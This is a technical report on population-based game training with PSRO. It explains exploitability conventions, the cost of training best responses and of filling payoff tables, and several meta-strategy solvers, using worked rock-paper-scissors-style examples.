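# Choosing which opponents to train against: best-response cost and meta-strategy solvers in population-based game training

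## Games, populations of policies and the training loop

Population-based game training methods use machine learning to produce strong players of competitive games such as poker, Stratego and StarCraft. They build up a collection of players one at a time, training each new player to beat some blend of the existing ones before adding it to the collection. Learning to beat one blend usually takes a whole run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), so only a few of the possible blends are used. A rule called the *meta-strategy solver* chooses them. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known framework of this kind, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO).

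### Why one policy can go round in circles

A *policy* is a complete rule for playing a game. For a large game it is usually a neural network that turns what a player has seen into a choice of action. (Many papers say "strategy" instead.) Rock-paper-scissors has three simple policies, and this table gives what the row policy scores against the column policy:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
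| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The game is *two-player zero-sum*, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. It is also *symmetric*, because both players choose from the same policies and the score depends only on which policies play each other.

Suppose a single policy learns rock-paper-scissors by *self-play*, training against the latest version of itself. It starts by always playing rock. The best reply to rock is paper, the best reply to paper is scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock, so after three rounds of training the policy is back where it began. Every round looks like progress because each version beats the previous one by a full point.

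Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace this problem to self-play's assumption that a policy which beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. This holds in a *transitive* game, where every policy has a rating $f$ and the score between two policies is the difference $f(\pi)-f(\pi')$. In such a game, the choice of opponent doesn't affect which policy scores best. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a looser definition, which requires only that if one policy beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third. Rock-paper-scissors meets neither definition. Balduzzi and colleagues also prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents such as neural networks is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and note that few games are purely one or the other.

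Even chess, where players are ranked by a single rating, has cycles. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) looked for them in human games from the online servers Lichess and FICS. The method converts the table of scores into a matrix of which strategy beats which, then cubes that matrix. Each diagonal entry of the result is the number of three-way cycles through one strategy.

The remedy is to keep the old policies. A player who holds rock, paper and scissors and picks one at random with equal probability cannot lose on average to anybody. A result from Balduzzi and colleagues suggests that merely keeping old policies can account for a good part of the benefit. They tested self-play on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player spreads ten coins over three areas and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. Self-play did worst when they judged it by its final policy. When they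 kept every policy it had produced, they were surprised to find that the population slightly beat two others whose training opponents a solver had picked. In their other test game, a relative of Blotto with smooth payoffs, self-play stayed last even as a population, though by a smaller margin.

### Mixtures, best responses and equilibrium

A *population* $P=\{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k\}$ is the finite set of policies that training has produced so far. A *mixture* $\sigma$ gives each of them a probability. The player draws one policy at the start of each game and keeps to it until the end, so the average score of a policy $\pi$ against the mixture is

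$$u(\pi,\sigma)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma(\pi_j)\,u(\pi,\pi_j).$$

A *best response* to $\sigma$ is a policy that makes this number as large as any policy can. The search runs over $\Pi$, the set of all possible policies, and not just over the population:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\sigma)=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}u(\pi,\sigma).$$

A *response oracle* is a procedure that finds a best response. It can be exact in small games, but a reinforcement-learning run gives at most an approximation. A response that scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum is called an $\varepsilon$-best response.

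In the *full game*, players can choose any policy in $\Pi$. For games like poker, the full game is far too large to write down. The *restricted game* allows only policies from the population. Its *payoff table* lists these policies' average scores against one another and is small enough to solve with standard methods.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of mixtures, one for each player, from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each policy with probability one third. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium mixture guarantees its owner at least a certain average payoff, the *value* of the game, whatever the opponent does. In a symmetric game that value is zero. However, an equilibrium mixture may not exploit a weak opponent. Against one who always plays rock, it still averages zero, while always playing paper would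 win every time.

### Exploitability, and which convention a paper uses

*Exploitability* measures how far a pair of mixtures $\sigma=(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ lies from equilibrium. It asks how much each player could gain by switching to a best response from the full game, and averages the two gains:

$$\epsilon(\sigma)=\frac{g_1+g_2}{2},\qquad g_1=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_1}u_1(\pi,\sigma_2)-u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2),\qquad g_2=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_2}u_2(\sigma_1,\pi)-u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2),$$

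where $g_i$ is player $i$'s gain, $u_i$ is that player's average score and $\Pi_i$ is that player's set of policies. The result is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

Papers differ on whether exploitability is the average or the sum of the two players' gains. Some use the average, including *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) and *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Lanctot and colleagues use the sum and call it NashConv. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) also uses the sum but calls it exploitability, so published exploitability figures for the same pair of mixtures can differ by a factor of two. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey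 of the framework by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), mentions a third convention, taking the larger gain, which can't be converted to the average or the sum without knowing both gains. From here on, this report uses exploitability to mean the average and halves any published two-player sum.

In a symmetric game, if both players use the same mixture, the score between them is zero, and exploitability is what the best opponent scores against that mixture. Always playing rock has exploitability 1, because paper wins a point from it every time. An even split between rock and paper has exploitability ½, because paper wins a point half the time and ties the other half.

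In small and medium games, a program can compute the maximum exactly by walking through the whole game tree, as Li and colleagues do. In large games this isn't possible, so researchers usually train an attacker and record its score. That score is only a lower bound, since a better attacker might have scored more. Bighashdel and colleagues quote a cautious description of a mixture that survives such a test: "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE". A low score in a paper about a large game supports only that limited claim, and the first thing to check is how much training the attacker had.

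Exploitability grades one mixture. *Population exploitability* grades the whole population by the best mixture anyone could make from it:

$$\mathcal{PE}(P)=\min_{\sigma\in\Delta(P)}\epsilon(\sigma),$$

where $\Delta(P)$ is the set of all mixtures of the population, taken for each player. Take a population of rock and paper, and put probability $p$ on paper. An opponent who plays paper scores $1-p$, one who plays scissors scores $2p-1$, and one who plays rock loses on average. The worse of the two threats is smallest where they are equal, at $p=2/3$, so the population exploitability is 1/3.

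That answer cannot be found from the restricted game alone. When only rock and paper are available, paper beats rock, so the equilibrium is to play paper every time. Scissors takes a full point from that strategy, so its exploitability is 1, compared with 1/3 for the best mixture of rock and paper. Yao and colleagues prefer population exploitability for tracking training because it cannot rise when a new policy joins, since every old mixture remains available. The exploitability of the restricted game's equilibrium can rise from one iteration to the next. They also prove that population exploitability reaches zero exactly when the population's mixtures include an equilibrium of the full game. The idea is older than their paper. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) has a version called "population effectivity", and *Self-Play PSRO* (2022)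 already uses the term "population exploitability". The measure's drawback is that computing it requires opponents from the full game that are not in the payoff table.

### The population simplex

*Simplex Neural Population Learning* (Liu, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) represents the set of mixtures geometrically as a *population simplex*. Each policy is a corner, and each mixture is a point whose position shows the weight on each policy. Two policies form a line segment, with the half-and-half mixture at its midpoint, three form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron. In general, $k$ policies form a simplex of $k-1$ dimensions. Each new policy adds a corner, and the old simplex becomes one face of the new one.

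Every point of the simplex has a best response, and in principle one could train it. The calculation above shows that on the segment between rock and paper, the best response is paper when paper's share is below two thirds and scissors when it is above. Infinitely many mixtures therefore share only two best responses, apart from the tie at the boundary. In a large game, nobody knows in advance where such boundaries lie, and finding the best response on either side takes a training run each time.

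### One iteration of PSRO

Lanctot and colleagues start the loop with a single policy that acts uniformly at random. In a symmetric game the players can share one population; otherwise each player has its own and trains responses to the other's mixture. One iteration then runs as follows.

1. The program fills in the payoff table. It plays the policies against one another many times and records average scores. Scores from earlier iterations remain valid, so only pairings that involve the newest policies need new games. The table still grows quickly with the number of players: $n$ players with $K$ policies each need $K^n$ entries, which is 100 for two players with ten policies and 1,000 for three.
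2. The meta-strategy solver takes the table and returns a point in the simplex. This mixture is the *response target*.
3. The response oracle trains a new policy against the target. Before each game it draws an opponent from the mixture, and the opponents themselves do not learn. With the opponents fixed, the learner faces an ordinary single-player problem, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm will do. This step is normally the expensive one.
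4. The new policy joins the population.
5. The program tests whether to stop. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, for symmetric games, the loop ends when the new response fails to score above zero against its target. Other common tests are a fixed number of iterations and a threshold on estimated exploitability.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, a mixture that no policy can beat is an equilibrium. So if an exact oracle's response scores zero against the target mixture, that mixture is an equilibrium, whichever solver picked it. A learned response might score zero only because its training went badly.

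A complete run on rock-paper-scissors is short enough to show here. The loop starts from rock, the oracle is exact, and the solver returns the equilibrium of the restricted game.

| Population | Response target | Exploitability of the target | Population exploitability | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | All rock | 1 | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | All paper | 1 | 1/3 | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | 0 | None scores above zero |

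The first iteration, which added paper, left the figure in the third column at 1 but reduced the figure in the fourth column from 1 to 1/3, so only the fourth column shows the gain.

After the loop ends, the population's policies still have to be combined for play. Standard practice is to run the training solver once more and play the mixture it returns. Li and colleagues use one solver to pick response targets and another to choose the final mixture. In principle, the two tasks don't need the same solver.

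### From fictitious play to PSRO

The earliest precursor of the loop is *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed around 1950. Each player repeatedly picks the best reply to an opponent assumed to draw at random from its own past moves. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that in finite two-player zero-sum games the accumulated play of both sides converges to the value of the game. Modern accounts usually have the players update simultaneously, but Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown had them take turns. Robinson's proof covers both versions, and in her numerical examples taking turns seemed to converge faster.

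*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the *double oracle* algorithm to plan paths for a robot that must cross a building while an adversary places sensors to watch it. The problem is hard because there are so many choices. Two sensors and a hundred possible sites already give 4,950 placements. The algorithm therefore starts with one path and one placement, solves that small game, and lets each side add its best response to the other's equilibrium mixture. It then solves the larger game and repeats.

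Each pair of responses also bounds the robot's cost in the full game. The robot's best path against the current sensor mixture gives the lower bound, and the worst sensor placement for the robot against the current mixture of paths gives the upper bound. The algorithm stops when the gap between them is small enough. This gap is the sum of what the two sides could gain by deviating, so half of it is exploitability in the sense used here. On a 54-by-45 grid with 328 possible placements, the algorithm took 47 iterations and 8.4 seconds, while solving the whole game directly as a linear program took 104.2 seconds.

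PSRO keeps the basic structure of double oracle and, according to Bighashdel and colleagues, generalises it in three ways. First, the response target can be any mixture that a solver returns, whereas double oracle always used the equilibrium of the restricted game. Second, the response oracle can be approximate and of any kind, including reinforcement learning, search and evolutionary methods. Third, payoffs are estimated from simulated play, whereas double oracle used exact payoffs. The second and third changes make large games feasible but introduce errors into the responses and the payoff table.

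Lanctot and colleagues wanted the extra freedom partly because agents that learn side by side tend to fit each other too closely. In a simple laser-tag game, pairs of policies that had learned together scored 30.44 on average, while pairs drawn from separate runs that differed only in the random seed scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. A parallel approximation of PSRO reduced the loss to 5.5%.

The first generalisation also let them describe several older methods as one loop with different choices of opponent. Fictitious play responds to an even mixture of all earlier policies, while double oracle responds to the equilibrium of the restricted game. Iterated best response puts all the weight on the newest finished policy, and independent learning puts it all on the opponent still in training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, fits league training, the method behind DeepMind's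 StarCraft system, into a similar scheme with three kinds of learner. Main agents train against themselves and all earlier versions in the population, league exploiters train against all previous agents, and main exploiters train only to beat the main agents.

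## Counting the cost of answering every mixture

Finding a best response to a mixture is a hard single-player problem. The learner isn't told which of the mixture's policies it is playing against, so it has to infer this from play, if it can.

In a game of two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a responder might face a mixture that gives equal weight to a policy that always plays rock and one that always plays paper. The best first move is paper, which beats one opponent and ties with the other, for an average of half a point. The opponent's first move reveals which policy it is, so the responder can always win the second round, with paper against the rock player and scissors against the paper player, and averages 1.5 points in total. A responder without memory averages at most 1 point.

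In general, after a history of play $h$, Bayes' rule revises the weight on each possible opponent:

$$\sigma(\pi_j\mid h)=\frac{\sigma(\pi_j)\,\Pr(h\mid\pi_j)}{\sum_{i}\sigma(\pi_i)\,\Pr(h\mid\pi_i)},$$

where $\Pr(h\mid\pi_j)$ is the probability that $\pi_j$ would have made the opponent's moves in $h$. A best response has to act well under every set of weights that play can lead to, and sometimes it has to give up a little early on to find out who the opponent is.

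Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, point out that the opponent's identity is a hidden variable, which makes the response problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one decision-maker who cannot see the full state. They also describe the usual solution, which requires that players never forget what they have seen and done. A single policy that randomises move by move can then replace the mixture, and the learner can treat the whole history as the state. This removes the hidden variable, but the learner now needs a move for every possible history. Even two possible observations at each of ten steps give 2,046 histories, and with two actions to choose from after each history, there are $2^{2046}$ deterministic policies, a number with 616 digits.

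Zhang and Sandholm (2024) note in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete in general. This means that a program can solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the problem's description, and that every other problem with this property reduces to it. Computer scientists expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case. Zhang and Sandholm list two kinds of zero-sum game with polynomial-time methods for finding an equilibrium: games in which both players see the full state, and games whose positions form a tree. Neither helps much here. In the first kind, a player facing a mixture still doesn't know which opponent was drawn from it. In the second, the time is polynomial in the size of the tree, and the tree of a large card game is far too big to traverse.

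### What training runs cost in practice

In practice, the response oracle trains on a fixed budget. Lanctot and colleagues warn that reaching a good response can take a long time, partly because a policy that starts from scratch may have to relearn basic behaviour that earlier policies already had.

Published budgets give a sense of scale, though mostly for small games. In Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek allowed each player 10,000 episodes (complete plays of the game) per response. Over 100 iterations, that comes to two million training episodes for the two players. In three simulated environments with continuous movement, they allowed 50,000 episodes per response for 50 iterations, or five million in total. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 20,000 episodes per response for Leduc poker and 30,000 for five-card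 Goofspiel, a bidding game, though a figure caption in the same paper gives ten times both numbers. For 13-card Goofspiel, Zhang and colleagues gave each method they compared up to 153.6 million environment steps for its whole run.

The only wall-clock times come from Liu and colleagues' work introducing the population simplex. They trained populations of up to eight policies on one TPU-v2, a Google machine-learning processor, and ran the games on 128 or 256 ordinary processors. Training took about a day for five-card Goofspiel and about three days for running-with-scissors, a game in which two players with a narrow view collect objects and then compare what they hold. Split evenly among the policies, that is at least three hours each for Goofspiel and nine for running-with-scissors, even though all the policies shared one network.

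### Counting the mixtures

Suppose someone wanted to answer every mixture anyway, at least on a grid where each weight is a multiple of 0.1. Each grid point is a way of handing out ten tenths among $k$ policies, so the number of points is

$$\binom{10+k-1}{k-1}.$$

| Policies | Mixtures on the grid | Time at one hour per response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 11 hours |
| 3 | 66 | 2.75 days |
| 5 | 1,001 | 42 days |
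| 8 | 19,448 | 2.2 years |
| 20 | 20,030,010 | about 2,285 years |

With a thousand machines, the eight-policy case would take less than a day, but the 20-policy case would still take more than two years. The grid is also coarse. With 20 policies, it leaves out the even mixture that fictitious play responds to, because at most ten policies can have nonzero weight when weights are multiples of 0.1. Halving the step to 0.05 raises the number of eight-policy mixtures to 888,030.

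A best response is chosen from all policies in the full game, so it remains a best response to the same mixture when the population grows and can be reused in later iterations. But adding a ninth policy to eight creates 24,310 new mixtures, more than the previous grid contained. Liu and colleagues call answering every point of the simplex computationally infeasible, since even a single response takes a lot of computation.

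### Many mixtures share a best response

The mixtures of rock and paper needed only two best responses in total, although the grid count treats each mixture as a separate problem. Other finite games behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a mixture has a unique best response, that policy is also the unique best response to every sufficiently close mixture. The simplex therefore divides into regions, with one best response in each.

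The proof uses the fact that a policy's score against a mixture is a weighted average of its scores against the members, so it changes linearly with the weights. Suppose the best response to $\sigma$ outscores every other policy by at least $\gamma$. Let $L$ be the greatest distance between its vector of scores against the population and any other policy's. Moving the mixture by a distance $d$ shrinks the lead by at most $Ld$, so the lead is still at least $\gamma/2$ at every mixture within $\gamma/(2L)$ of $\sigma$. Linearity also makes the regions convex, so a policy that is best at two mixtures is best at every mixture between them.

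A population of two policies, A and B, is enough to show this. Suppose the full game has three responses, X, Y and Z, and let $p$ be the weight on B.

| Response | Score against A | Score against B | Score against the mixture | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | −1 | $1-2p$ | $p<0.35$ |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | $0.3$ | $0.35<p<0.65$ |
| Z | −1 | 1 | $2p-1$ | $p>0.65$ |

X and Y tie at $p=0.35$, where $1-2p=0.3$, and Y and Z tie at $p=0.65$. A grid with step 0.1 would take eleven training runs and produce three different policies.

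Only Y beats both A and B, since X and Z each lose a full point to one of them. But Y is not the best response to either A alone or B alone, so training against each separately never finds it. If A beats B, the equilibrium of the restricted game plays only A, so double oracle trains X.

In real sequential games, a region belongs to a group of equivalent policies rather than to a single policy, because policies score the same against every mixture if they differ only in situations that no member of the population ever brings about. The boundaries between regions also blur when responses are learned, because training is approximate. At $p=0.4$, Y scores 0.3 and X scores 0.2, so a training run that may fall 0.1 short of the optimum could return either.

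Games with a continuous range of choices may have no regions of mixtures that share a best response. Suppose the responder names a number, the opponent picks 0 or 1, and the responder loses the square of the difference. If the opponent picks 1 with probability $p$, the best number to name is $p$, so every mixture has its own best response.

### Why nobody can draw the regions in advance

If the regions were known, one training run in each would be enough. But finding the boundary at 0.35, where X and Y score equally, requires both of their scores, and the payoff table records only how A and B do against each other. Suppose the full game also contained a policy W that scores 0.5 against both A and B. W would be best from 0.25 to 0.75 and Y would be best nowhere, but the table for A and B would not change.

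An exact oracle would let us skip some mixtures. Plotted against $p$, the best response's score is the highest of several straight lines, one for each policy, so it forms a convex curve. Between any two of its points, the curve can't rise above the straight line joining them, and it can't fall below the line of any policy already trained. Where these two bounds meet, no new policy can score higher, so we don't need to train another response.

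On the segment between A and B, runs at the two ends produce X and Z. The bounds at the midpoint are then 0 and 1, and a run there produces Y. Two more runs, at the crossings 0.35 and 0.65, find nothing better, which proves that the map is complete. This method takes five runs, compared with eleven for the grid, although two of the five only confirm a boundary. With larger populations, the crossings become the corners of many-dimensional regions, and there can be very many of them. Reinforcement learning also undermines the method, because a run that finds nothing better may have trained badly.

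Random sampling avoids the bookkeeping. If a region fills a share $c$ of the simplex, $N$ mixtures drawn uniformly hit it at least once with probability $1-(1-c)^N$. Y's region has $c=0.3$, so ten draws find it 97% of the time. With $c=0.001$, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 draws. Zhang and colleagues use a bound of this form to analyse their own method, which trains against several sampled mixtures. In their bound, $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the game, and its size can't be determined from the payoff table.

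They also plotted several small matrix games with three-policy populations and found large regions of the triangle where every mixture led to the same population exploitability after the response was added. That is encouraging for three policies, but some regions shrink quickly as the population grows. The mixtures that give one particular policy more than half the weight fill a quarter of the simplex for three policies, 1/128 for eight and 1/524,288 for 20. In a large population, uniform sampling would almost never find a response that is best only in such a region, though training against that one policy would find it at once.

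### Filling the payoff table can cost more than training

These counts cover only training. Zhang and Sandholm likewise attribute all of double oracle's computation to the best responses and the number of iterations, because solving the restricted game is quick (about 50 milliseconds on a desktop processor in the population simplex experiments). But their analysis uses exact payoffs. PSRO has to estimate its payoffs by playing games, and two papers from 2026 argue that this step takes most of the time.

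*Simulation-Free PSRO* makes the claim in general terms. With $n$ players, $k$ policies each and $M$ games per combination of policies, an iteration that adds one policy for every player needs

$$M\left[k^n-(k-1)^n\right]$$

new games. The paper's example has four players, ten policies each and 1,000 games per combination, which makes 3.439 million games, against about 10,000 episodes to train one response. The comparison is a little unfair, because four players need four responses. Simulation still outweighs training by a factor of 86.

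The measured differences are smaller. Standard PSRO took 2.58 times as long as the paper's method in Leduc poker, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. If training took equally long under both methods, simulation took at least 61%, 45% and 84% of PSRO's time, respectively. So the claim holds clearly for Leduc poker and three-player Goofspiel, but less clearly for two-player Goofspiel. The experiments used small games and small networks on a desktop processor, conditions in which training takes little time.

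Despite its name, the alternative method still plays games to train, but it skips the separate round of games that fills the table. It keeps a window of at most 30 policies and records how each new response scores against them during training. These records are rough because they include games from before the response was any good, but they only need to be accurate enough to identify a weak policy to remove. To find one, the program computes the equilibrium of the rough table, sets aside the policies that the equilibrium uses, and repeats with the rest until none remain. It then removes the policy with the smallest weight in the last group. In both two-player games, the method reached lower exploitability than standard PSRO.

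Avoiding simulation causes a problem at the end of the run, when somebody has to choose a mixture to play. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues scored every method on the Nash mixture of its policies, and they acknowledge that a method without simulation has no accurate table from which to compute one. Filling the table at the end would take as much simulation as standard PSRO, which plays each pairing only once. In a symmetric two-player game, a table for 100 policies requires 4,950 pairings whether it is filled gradually or all at once. The method still saves simulation only if the final mixture comes from the 30 policies in the window, which have 435 pairings.

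Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, reach the same conclusion for attackers and defenders in simulated computer networks, where estimating each payoff takes many runs of a slow simulator. They base this on how the costs grow and do not report a timing comparison with training. They simulate the payoffs that matter most and predict the others with a learned model.

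A player's gain from deviating depends only on payoffs against policies that the opponent's equilibrium mixture uses. Suppose the players have $n_1$ and $n_2$ policies, of which their equilibrium mixtures use $s_1$ and $s_2$. The entries that matter then number

$$n_1s_2+n_2s_1-s_1s_2.$$

In a 21-by-21 table, this is 80 of the 441 entries if each mixture uses two policies, but 360 if each uses twelve. The experimental results fit this count. Over a run, the method used 256 payoff episodes, compared with 784 for filling the whole table. It lost no measurable accuracy in a synthetic game where mixtures use few policies. In a version of Colonel Blotto where they use many, its final exploitability was 0.082, compared with 0.045 for the full table. Exploitability here is the larger of the two players' gains, as a fraction of the payoff range.

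### Where simulation overtakes training

Whether training or simulation dominates depends on the number of episodes per response, $B$, the number of games per pairing, $M$, and the size of the population, $k$. In a symmetric two-player game, training $k$ policies takes about $kB$ episodes, while the table has $k(k-1)/2$ pairings of different policies. The two totals are equal when

$$kB=\frac{M\,k(k-1)}{2},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad k-1=\frac{2B}{M}.$$

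Total simulation therefore exceeds total training at about $2B/M$ policies. Within a single iteration, simulation exceeds training at about $B/M$ policies, because the newest policy has to play all the earlier ones. If each player has a separate population, the table and the training both roughly double, so the crossover stays at $2B/M$ policies per player.

The choice of $M$ depends on how accurate the table needs to be. For scores between −1 and 1, the standard error of an average over $M$ games is at most $1/\sqrt{M}$, or about 0.03 for 1,000 games and 0.1 for 100. At 1,000 games per pairing, the poker budget of 10,000 episodes per response gives a crossover at 20 policies, so a run of 100 iterations would spend most of its episodes on the table. With the budget of 50,000 episodes in the continuous environments, the crossover is at 100 policies, and those runs stopped after 50 iterations.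 Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek describe response training as the step that makes PSRO computationally prohibitive. By this estimate, that is true of the continuous environments but probably not of poker. Their efficiency figures count only training episodes, so they can't be used to check this.

A training episode also takes more compute than a game played for the table, since the learner has to update its network as well as play. If it takes $r$ times as much, the crossover moves to $2rB/M$. Table games are also easier to run in parallel, because no policy changes while they are in progress. If a large network needs a million episodes per response and each pairing is played 1,000 times, the crossover is 2,000 policies even with $r=1$. According to Zhang and Sandholm, double oracle methods typically need only tens or hundreds of iterations in practice, so training still takes most of the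 compute for such a network.

More players change the result drastically. The table has $k^n$ entries, while training takes $nkB$ episodes, so the crossover falls to about $(nB/M)^{1/(n-1)}$ policies per player. With 1,000 games per combination:

| Players | New games when the tenth policies join | Crossover, 10,000 episodes per response | Crossover, 1 million episodes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
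| 2 | 19,000 | 20 policies | 2,000 policies |
| 3 | 271,000 | 5 to 6 policies | 55 policies |
| 4 | 3,439,000 | 3 to 4 policies | 16 policies |

Once each player in a four-player run has about 16 policies, filling the payoff table takes more episodes than training does, even at a million episodes per response, unless part of the table is left empty.

The amount of simulation grows with the number of policies that join the population, while the amount of training grows with the number of mixtures the program answers, whether or not it keeps the resulting policies. Answering 100 mixtures and keeping one policy takes 100 training runs but adds only one policy's games to the payoff table. Filling the table with less computation makes larger populations practical, but each additional mixture still requires a training run.

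## Choosing a mixture from the population's own results

Most meta-strategy solvers use only the payoff table. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to policies that other members of the population already beat. The following table shows a population of three policies, which is small enough to work through by hand. Each entry is the row policy's score against the column policy.

| | A | B | C |
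|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −2 | 1 | 0 |

As in rock-paper-scissors, each policy beats one of the others and loses to the other, but A's win over C is worth two points.

### The Nash mixture

In a two-player zero-sum game, a linear program finds the Nash mixture that double oracle responds to. The program looks for the weights $x_i$ that guarantee the highest score $v$:

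$$\max_{x,\,v}\; v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i\,u(\pi_i,\pi_j)\ge v\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad \sum_i x_i=1,\qquad x_i\ge 0.$$

According to *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026), the standard way to compute the mixture in PSRO uses one constraint for each policy the opponent might play.

In a symmetric game $v$ is zero, so the constraints for A, B and C are $x_B\ge 2x_C$, $x_C\ge x_A$ and $2x_A\ge x_B$. Together they give $x_B\ge 2x_C\ge 2x_A\ge x_B$, so $x_B=2x_C=2x_A$ and the equilibrium is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Although A has the biggest win, B gets the most weight because its wins over A keep an opponent from profiting by always playing A.

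This target is appealing because no policy in the population, and no mixture of them, scores above zero against it. Any response that does must therefore be new, so training with an exact oracle never wastes a run on a copy of an existing policy.

The restricted game may have several equilibria, and then the target depends on which one the program returns. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, saw this problem in random matrix games when they tested the parallel approximation from the original PSRO paper, in which every policy keeps training against the equilibrium of the policies below it. Randomness in computing the equilibrium changed the best responses at the lower levels, which then destabilized all the levels above.

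### Overfitting to the restricted equilibrium

The more common complaint is that a response to the Nash mixture can be too narrow. The equilibrium often gives many policies no weight, so the learner never plays against them. In the earlier run on rock-paper-scissors, scissors trained only against paper, so its training did not penalize losing to rock. The problem is worse in a long game, because the policies with no weight may lead to situations the learner has never seen.

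Lanctot and colleagues gave this as a reason for trying other solvers. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), in which a language model writes the policies as code, describes an extreme case. It suggests that the equilibrium often puts most of its weight on the newest policy, so a model shown only the policies with substantial weight may see a single opponent and write a brittle counter to it.

Bighashdel and colleagues describe a related problem that would remain even if every response were perfect. The equilibrium of a few policies reflects only those policies, and training against another mixture of them might produce a more useful response.

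Both problems may be temporary. Once scissors joins rock and paper, the new equilibrium gives rock a third of the weight, so the next learner has to train against it. Correcting the overfitting takes extra training runs.

### Uniform weights

The simplest alternative gives every policy the same weight, which turns PSRO into fictitious play. It needs no payoff table during training, so there is no need to simulate games to fill one. Balduzzi and colleagues found that equal weighting did about as well as the Nash mixture in Colonel Blotto and in their smooth variant of the game.

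This solver's weakness is that it doesn't account for how good the policies are. After a hundred policies, the initial random policy is still the opponent in 1% of the training games. The solver gives a strong policy more weight only if training produces the same policy again.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the population starts with rock, the first best response is paper. Against an even mixture of rock and paper, paper scores ½ and scissors scores 0, so the second response is paper again. Paper now has two thirds of the weight, and paper and scissors tie as best responses. If the oracle returns paper a third time, scissors becomes the only best response on the next run. Finding scissors therefore takes three or four runs, compared with two when training against the Nash mixture.

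The copies have to stay in the population. A program that deletes duplicates to save space would keep returning to the even mixture of rock and paper, train paper every time and never find scissors.

### A minimum weight for every policy

Lanctot and colleagues introduced a compromise, *projected replicator dynamics*. Replicator dynamics come from evolutionary biology. A policy's weight grows when it scores above the mixture's average and shrinks when it scores below:

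$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\big[u(\pi_i,\sigma)-u(x,\sigma)\big],$$

where $x$ is the player's own mixture and $\sigma$ is the opponent's. The solver takes small steps in this direction. Whenever a weight falls below a floor of $\gamma/k$, where $k$ is the number of policies, the solver moves the mixture to the nearest one that respects the floor.

For rock and paper, replicator dynamics alone would move all the weight onto paper. With $\gamma=0.4$ the floor is 0.2, so the learner still meets rock in a fifth of its games. Scissors remains the best response, but in a longer game the learner would also get some practice against rock-like play. If $\gamma$ were above 2/3, rock would have more than a third of the weight and the best response would be another copy of paper, as it is under uniform weighting.

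The floor also has no effect on mixtures that are already spread out. For A, B and C it would be about 0.13, which is below the smallest weight in their equilibrium, 0.25. In a large population, the floor is tiny for each policy but adds up. If the dynamics push all but one of a hundred policies down to the floor, those 99 still share 39.6% of the weight.

Lanctot and colleagues tested the idea in Leduc poker, using their parallel approximation of PSRO. Of the values they tried, $\gamma=0.4$ gave the lowest exploitability, and replicator dynamics did better than regret matching and Exp3. Against fixed opponents, $\gamma=0.1$ gave the highest payoff, and the choice of solver made little difference.

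Lanctot and colleagues also compared both forms of PSRO with neural fictitious self-play, which trains against an average of all its past policies. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first, but neural fictitious self-play's ended lower. This isn't clear evidence for uniform weighting, because neural fictitious self-play also trains a network to imitate its average play move by move, which they think made it more accurate late in a hand.

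### Regret matching

Regret matching keeps a running total for each policy of how much better it would have done than the current mixture:

$$R_i\leftarrow R_i+u(\pi_i,\sigma)-u(x,\sigma),\qquad x_i=\frac{\max(R_i,0)}{\sum_j\max(R_j,0)}.$$

If no total is positive, the weights are equal. After many steps, the solver returns the average of the mixtures from all steps. In two-player zero-sum games, this average approaches an equilibrium.

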